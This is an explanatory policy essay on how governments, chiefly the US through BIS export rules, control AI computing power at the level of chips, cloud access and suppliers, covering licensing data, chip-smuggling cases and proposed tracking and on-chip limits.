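# Chips, cloud access or suppliers: where AI governance should control computing power

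## What computing power is, and three places to control it

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors also called accelerators. The developer of a leading model needs many thousands of them working together. Because so much of AI depends on compute, governments have begun to control it as a way to influence the whole field. The United States has gone furthest, mainly through export controls aimed at China.

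A government can control computing power at three places. It can control the hardware, with rules on who may buy, ship, hold or move chips and the servers that contain them. It can control access, with rules on who may use chips that someone else holds. Or it can require suppliers, the companies that design, manufacture or sell chips or chipmaking tools, to restrict their own customers.

Suppose an American company designs a batch of AI chips and a factory in Taiwan makes them. A company in Malaysia buys them, installs them in a data centre there and rents them over the internet to a firm in Shanghai. The Shanghai firm can now use the chips even though none of them has entered China. If a government cares what that firm can do, which of these companies should it regulate?

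Although the example is invented, arrangements like it are common. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

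### A service that chips deliver over time

A chip is an object that its owner can pack up, sell or lock in a room. Compute is the operations the chip performs each second while it is switched on and supplied with work. It can't be stored, so the compute a chip could have provided during an idle hour is lost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a chip has a finite throughput, so two customers can't use the same portion of its computing power at once.

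A company can use a chip's computing power without having the chip itself. The user, who can be anywhere with a decent connection, sends instructions over a network, the chip carries them out, and the results come back the same way. Whoever holds the chip keeps final control over its use, because the holder sets up the network through which the instructions arrive and can simply switch the chip off.

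Most AI developers rent their computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the large upfront cost of a data centre and to economies of scale, since a company that runs many chips gets its power, land, cooling and connections more cheaply. They call a company that makes such computing power available a compute provider, and the service is usually called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). An IaaS customer decides what the chips will compute and may train its own model on them. Heim and colleagues' definition leaves out services such as finished chatbots, whose users also set chips to work but don't decide what they compute.

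Customers can rent chips for years without ever possessing them. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

### From the toolmaker to the user

The supply chain begins with toolmakers, who build the machines that make chips. The most important are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Toolmakers sell to foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The designs come from companies such as Nvidia, which typically own no foundries. Packaging companies then join the finished processor to its memory and test it. Server makers build the packaged chips into machines, commonly with eight chips to a server or, in Nvidia's larger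 systems, 72 to a rack.

Once the hardware is installed, the remaining steps are services. A data-centre owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A compute provider runs the servers and rents them out. The user trains a model on them, or runs a finished model for its own customers. In the Malaysian case one company is both data-centre owner and compute provider, but different companies often fill these roles. In an arrangement called co-location, a landlord leases space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own servers. A landlord, a server owner and a reseller may therefore stand between a chip in Malaysia and its user in Shanghai, each with contracts only with the parties next to it in the chain. At the other extreme, Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out compute and trains its own models.

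### How to measure a chip

Export officials need a number for how powerful a chip is. The one that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses is total processing performance, or TPP. It starts from the operation that AI chips perform most, the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. If M is the highest rate at which the chip can do this, in trillions a second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers that it works on, then

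TPP = 2 × M × b

The formula includes a 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Manufacturers' figures usually include this doubling already, so it is easy to apply it twice by mistake. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 989.5 × 16, which is 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful just because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same at either length.

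The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, according to the table in National Law Review (2026). TPP can be added across chips, so if INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they totaled roughly 83 million TPP, about as much as 5,200 H100s.

TPP is a rate, so it doesn't account for how long the chips run. A server that a customer rents for a day has the same TPP as one that a company owns for five years. The number of operations available for training depends on both the rate and the time. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 operations. A single H100 at its peak 16-bit rate would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 20,000 of them would need about 58 days. In practice they would take longer, because no training run keeps every chip at its peak. TPP also ignores memory and the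 speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well large groups of chips work together.

### Four properties, and which of them survive renting

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. They rate compute high on all four, and no other ingredient rates nearly as high. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they are easy to copy. Once people have downloaded a paper, taking the original off the web achieves very little.

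Much of the support for these ratings comes from chips as physical objects. The properties carry over to rented computing power unevenly.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. An owner might conceal one underground, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. But if a firm in Shanghai rents machines in a Malaysian data centre, you can't tell from a photograph of the building. The provider can detect the rental because, as Heim and colleagues note, providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A government can detect it only if the provider reports it or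 the government has its own intelligence.

Excludability carries over best, but the power to exclude shifts when a chip is sold. The seller can refuse a buyer only before the sale. After that, the chip's holder can deny others access, and a compute provider can cut off a customer at any time during the contract.

Chips are easy to count, and their performance is published. Rented computing power is in some ways even easier to measure, because providers meter it for billing. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also work out how much compute a job has used and whether it involved training a large model, without reading the customer's code or data. But each provider meters only its own machines, so if a customer spreads its work over several data centres, a trick that Tan mentions, each one records only a fraction of the total.

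Concentration is greatest in the making of chips. Besides ASML's monopoly, Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (the main kind of AI chip), and that TSMC has about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes. The TSMC figure dates from 2020, and they warn that this concentration could change. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also dominate compute provision outside China, but that business is easier to enter. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas the Malaysian company in the example needed money, a site, electricity and someone willing to sell it chips.

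### Some terms of export law

The American rules on chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. They apply to *items*, which include software and technology as well as physical goods. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* begins by defining an *export* as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A *re-export* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change in who uses an item, or in what they use it for, within a single foreign country. For example, the Malaysian company would make an in-country transfer if it handed its servers to another firm in Malaysia.

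A *licence* is BIS's permission for one of these transactions. Whether a company needs one can depend on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. Under an *end-use control*, it depends on how the item will be used, and usually on what the exporter knows about that use. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the item will be put to a controlled use, so it cannot avoid the licence requirement just by not asking.

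*Country Group D:5* is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules generally treat Macau the same way. They also cover a company located elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm counts as Chinese under the rules.

These terms fit the first half of the Malaysian case reasonably well. If the finished chips go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, that is a re-export. American rules can apply to a chip that never enters the United States if American technology or tools were used to make it. The terms are harder to apply to the second half, because no chip moves or changes hands when the firm in Shanghai logs in. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal, but BIS has since taken the position that its rules prohibited some of them from 2023 onward.

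### Whom each control would bind

Control of hardware would bind the companies that ship or hold the chips. The seller would need a licence before sending them to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the United States has required such a licence since 19 November 2026, except when the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The Malaysian company would then need permission to resell or move the chips. If the rule went no further, it would not cover the rental, and the firm in Shanghai could continue renting.

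Control of access would apply to the Malaysian company in its other role, as a compute provider. It would have to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do, and refuse some customers. If it sold through a reseller, the checks would have to cover the reseller's customers as well. Malaysia's government could impose these duties directly. The US government could impose them less directly, because BIS can attach conditions to the licence to ship the chips to Malaysia.

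Control through suppliers would bind companies that have probably never dealt with the firm in Shanghai. The Taiwanese foundry might have to check whose designs it is making. The American designer might have to check, under a rule or its own sales contracts, which server makers and data centres end up with its chips. ASML might have to refuse to supply its machines to certain foundries.

The three kinds of control overlap, most obviously at the point of sale. A company that sells chips it designed is both an exporter subject to hardware controls and a supplier that must vet its customers. Judging by the summary in Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the BIS rule of November 2026 uses all three kinds. Even its control of access falls partly on the seller, who must now find out who will use the data centre in Malaysia.

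## Controlling the sale and shipment of chips

Before a company exports an AI chip, it has to work out how powerful the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters. If export controls cover the sale, the company applies to BIS, which decides whether to grant a licence. The last step, enforcement, depends on someone noticing when chips end up somewhere they are not allowed.

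Much of the recent argument has been about Nvidia's H200. It has the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which BIS starts putting data-centre chips in its strictest class, so an exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to China or anywhere else in Country Group D:5. Since October 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send one to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, wherever the buyer takes delivery. BIS has extended the requirement to some other destinations, most recently in November 2026.

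BIS reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State. Where its rules set a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason not to. Where the rules set *case-by-case review*, there is no default answer. The difference matters a great deal because few companies apply when they expect a refusal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small US agency, enforces the export rules. Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can fine a company that didn't know what was happening to its chips, but it is reportedly reluctant to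 do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that sellers have an incentive to check only as much as the law requires.

### Why BIS changed its measures

BIS's first rule on AI chips, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train a large model by splitting the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle.

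The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by lowering either one. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both kept all the processing power that BIS was measuring. A good engineering team could manage with the slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in the technical paper on its V3 model (2024) that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s.

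In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 now needs a licence however slow its links are. On its own this change would have left another way out, because a buyer could reach the same total with a larger number of weaker chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

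The area counts only silicon made with an advanced process. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest class if its density is at least 5.92. Many chips below these limits fall into a lower class, which is also controlled. These rules affected four Nvidia chips as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 measures | October 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
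| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia released the H20 after the change, clearly designing it to fall just below the threshold. The lower class starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20 is 32 points below that. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, then began to grant licences for it that summer. Any published threshold encourages companies to design chips just below it. BIS can move the threshold, but each time, the companies will already have sold some chips.

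### The January 2026 rule

Until the end of 2025, applications to export H200s to China faced a presumption of denial. In December, President Trump agreed to allow some sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January by moving certain chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads and writes its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 passes easily. AMD's MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 fails, with a TPP of about 36,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit the limits.

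The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if the chips would travel from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Singapore. The policy also means that chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are as powerful as the application claims and no more powerful.

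The exporter also has to show that China is not getting chips at the expense of American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American users have received 600,000 H200s, up to 300,000 can go to China, or one third of the combined total. The cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit the total computing power that China can buy across all qualifying products. A company can also sell more of a chip in China as its American sales grow.

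The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order won't delay any American order, existing or new, and won't take up foundry capacity that would otherwise have made equally or more advanced chips for American users. BIS can check the first assurance against order books. The second is much harder to check, because it depends on what a factory in Taiwan would have produced without the Chinese order.

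The remaining conditions cover how the chips are used. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list any remote users who are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or several other places. The hardware licence therefore also gives some control over remote access. But BIS relies on the buyer to run the checks and has little means of verifying that it does. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

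Members of Congress from the president's party disliked the rule. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The rule still restricts sales, and how much it allows depends on how BIS reviews the applications.

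### Licences, and the chips that followed

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures from records that Mast's committee released in November. The approved chips include 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

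Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The timing somewhat weakens his criticism, because only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew them, and restored them in June. BIS was also far from approving everything, since Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. BIS says the January rule added significant security requirements.

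An approval permits a shipment but doesn't guarantee it. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". But Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia didn't say how many chips it sold. If each sold for between $25,000 and $30,000, which is a guess, the total would be 80,000 to 96,000, roughly a tenth of the number that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May.

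Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these products to China, and gave no reason. The products had made up about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

Beijing also restricted imports, so the small shipments are not evidence that the American rule was strict. Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres* reports that Chinese regulators ordered state-funded data centres to use domestic chips in November 2025. According to Business Today, China first allowed H200 sales only in the quarter before the $2.4 billion one. So for part of 2026, the United States had licensed chips that Chinese companies could not yet import.

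### Evidence of diversion

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. It is harder to document than licensed sales, which leave records, because everyone involved tries to hide it. The evidence ranges from guilty pleas to estimates based largely on news reports.

In one case, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and export offences. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which would be a little over 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

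Prosecutors have made much larger accusations. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in Southeast Asia, only part of which allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). In an earlier case that Grunewald and Fist describe, Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Charges and arrests show what investigators believe and are willing to argue in court, but they don't establish that the chips arrived.

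The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is at an even earlier stage. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports Bloomberg's calculation that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), and the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

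On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American-controlled items. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not assert that Megaspeed had diverted anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the American and Singaporean inquiries were still open when BIS acted. The listing may change little. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and McGuire objects that BIS left out a provision extending the listing to foreign-made chips, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). Without it, he argues, Megaspeed could still buy such chips unless some other rule covers them.

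Some of the most specific evidence comes from loan documents. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reported by Bloomberg, describes filings about a data-centre project in Shanghai. One company there offered a rack containing 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan. The reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database, which matched it to a model from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Another company described a second Blackwell server at the site. Exporting either to China has always required a US licence, and the Trump administration has not approved Blackwell sales there. The filings are therefore good evidence that restricted hardware reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence of who took it there. The company that pledged the rack provides services to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed's founder has ties to investors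 in the project, but Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the hardware.

The report on China Telecom is less conclusive. Lava, an Israeli security firm, used data from Nvidia's monitoring software to identify 32 B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not establish where they physically were. If China Telecom holds the chips, supplying them required a licence wherever they are, because the company is headquartered in China. If it only connects another firm's servers, that firm still has to be identified. Thirty-two chips would fill four ordinary servers, so the finding gives almost no indication of scale.

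Grunewald and Fist, the usual source for the scale of smuggling, estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They took the cases that journalists had reported, allowed for doubts about each, and used a probabilistic model to extrapolate to unreported cases.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed quantities that implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same stock. Elsewhere, the researchers write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips. That is too confident given a range that starts at 10,000, so the range is the better guide.

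Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. That range is so wide that smuggling could be a minor problem or could largely defeat the controls.

Nvidia calls the problem "a drop in the bucket" and told Tom's Hardware that diversion amounts to less than half of one percent, based on recent court cases. This does not necessarily contradict the estimate, because Nvidia's figure appears to be a share of all controlled American products, and a small part of Nvidia's sales could be a large part of China's supply. Court cases also include only the diversion that investigators catch. But Nvidia no longer disputes that diversion happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips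 into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*).

By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for 879,868 chips, more than six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in a whole year. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips, licensing policy would have mattered far more to China's computing power than smuggling on that scale.

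### Is it better to refuse the sale?

A chip sale is comparatively easy to govern because it is a single event involving a physical object. BIS knows exactly how many chips it has approved. When it refuses a buyer, it doesn't have to watch that buyer afterwards, read its logs or work out what sort of model it is training, because the buyer doesn't have the chip.

The diversion cases show that both advantages have limits. The count is exact only for lawful trade, and the highest estimate for smuggling is more than ten times the lowest. BIS can also stop watching only the buyers it refuses. Bloomberg notes that many smuggled products were first sold to someone in an unrestricted place. If BIS refuses a firm in Shanghai, it has to worry more about buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, who are far more numerous. Checking chips after sale can help, but refusing buyers was meant to avoid that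 kind of monitoring.

Critics also object that performance thresholds apply regardless of what the chips are for. A Chinese university that wants H200s for cancer research needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. Defenders can reply that the thresholds don't cover most computers, and that BIS can approve harmless buyers one at a time. The approvals of 2026 show how difficult that is. BYD makes cars and could use 4,000 chips to develop driver-assistance software, yet the Pentagon has put the company on its military list. A licence officer can't tell from looking at the company what the chips will be used for in two years, because even a harmless buyer can change its plans or resell them.

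I̶t̶ follows that hardware control will always stop some people who would have done no harm.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the others could do, and on whether the harmless users could meet their needs by renting computing power that the provider can cut off.

Huang has argued that America gains when China's AI industry depends on American hardware, and that the controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero. This was partly because Beijing was telling state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips. Chinese developers hadn't found domestic chips an easy substitute. Grunewald and Fist cite data showing that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Mast and Rick Crawford,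 who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, asserted in the committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. They made the claim just after a classified briefing, so outsiders can't examine the evidence behind it.

The objection about time is harder to answer, because a chip keeps working for years after the sale, even if policy changes. When Nvidia stopped its shipments in November 2026, the chips it had already delivered kept running. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with the A100, which it describes as five years old, have tripled in price and can cost about $82,000, so buyers still find them useful. About 640 H200s running at their peak rate for five years could perform the 10^26 operations that President Biden's order used as its reporting threshold.

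Supporters of hardware control have two replies. The first is that chips become outdated. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, and a developer that wants to keep up with the leaders has to keep buying, so BIS can decide each time whether to allow the sale. The second is that refusing a sale denies the buyer every year of computing that the chip would have provided. Both replies are sound, but they apply only to chips that have not yet been sold. An ordinary export licence gives BIS no way to switch a chip off after it has approved the sale.

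## Keeping control of a chip after it is sold

Once chips reach the Malaysian company in the earlier example, BIS knows little about them beyond what is in the export papers. Researchers and legislators have proposed four ways to change that. A registry would record who holds each chip. A location check would confirm roughly where the chip is. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips. Chipmakers could build limits into the chip, so that it slows down or stops unless someone renews its permission to run.

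Only the built-in limits would stop anyone from using a chip. Registries, location checks and inspections supply information, and BIS would still have to act on it.

### Records and visits

A registry would use serial numbers to follow each chip from the factory to the data centre and eventually to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this to the accounts inspectors use to track nuclear material. Starting a registry would be fairly easy because few factories make advanced chips.

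Keeping a chip registry up to date would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers, and they think it impractical to follow every chip. BIS's records add up past shipments and don't show which chips are in a building today. However, one BIS programme, for data centres approved in advance, already requires operators to keep an inventory and report on it twice a year. Extending that duty to other large buyers would create much of a registry.

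Inspectors need such a record because they can't tell that a chip is missing unless they know it should be there. They don't need to check every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 2,300 chips and a tenth of them are missing. If inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

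Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, and BIS has only a handful of officers in Asia to do it. They would keep visits for risky exports and use video tours, which they rate as moderately effective, for the rest. They also suggest that BIS or an auditor ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips. Private auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system yet for accrediting them.

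### Locating a chip by its reply time

A location check can run continuously and needs no visit. The best-developed method uses *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known places. A server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, then returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip is replying, and the server measures how long the reply took.

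Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. In practice the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

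A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one leaves a wide range of possible locations. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore, might take 30 milliseconds to reply over a congested network. That would show only that the chip is within 4,500 km of the server, an area that includes Hong Kong and Shanghai. The operator would have to try again or use a server closer to the chip. Using several servers also narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

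The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, set out the method and judged it the most promising approach. The method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. According to Ansari, the report estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

There is also some practical evidence that the method works. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two unnamed sources who say Google uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found reply-time checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommended combining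 them with a small number of inspections.

The inspections are useful partly because a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. The method can't find a chip in a warehouse, on a ship, or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline. Software checks are also easier to deceive than checks built into hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges this, but expects software checks to deter smugglers who would have to disguise thousands of chips.

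Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or for what purpose. The Malaysian company's servers could pass the check every day while the firm in Shanghai trained its model on them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the location of a chip, the identity of its user and the purpose of the work as separate questions. Answering the last two depends mainly on what compute providers know about their customers.

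### Nvidia's location tool

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed rules on chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who supports the rules, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when reporters asked about his account.

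Nvidia's later conduct supports him. The company had introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement would therefore cover the Malaysian company.

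The tool is a small program on each server that sends data about the chips to an Nvidia service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses these data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. Customers can then show the results to BIS during an audit.

Nvidia says the tool can cryptographically confirm the identity of its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It also monitors the older Hopper chips, but without cryptographic proof of their identity. This gap is significant because the Hopper chips include the H200s that BIS has been licensing for export to China.

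Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this number measures how widely customers have installed the tool, not how well it detects diversion. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The tool largely settles whether a chipmaker can track its chips at all, but it is still unknown whether it works when an owner doesn't cooperate.

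### Limits built into the chip

Chipmakers could go further and make a chip enforce rules itself. In one design Ansari describes, engineers would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks part of the chip's logic until the owner supplies a new licence, a message signed by whoever has authority over the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would need about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

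In one design, a chip whose licence expires keeps running at 1 percent of its normal performance. In another, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors everything that goes in and out. The second processor could count the chip's operations or check that a training run followed agreed rules.

Licences like these would answer the objection that an export decision lasts as long as the chip does. If the H200s that Nvidia delivered to China in 2026 had needed a new licence every few months, a change of policy that ended new shipments would also have stopped those chips from working within months. But nobody has built such a system into a chip and tested whether it withstands an attack by the chip's owner.

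Ansari rates 20 controls of this general kind by how close they are to use. The scale has four levels, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use to judge how mature a technology is. The controls in this section fall as follows:

| Rating | Criterion | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | Physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering work but no fundamental research | Chip registry; location checks in software |
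| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware; counting operations on the chip; built-in off-switches |
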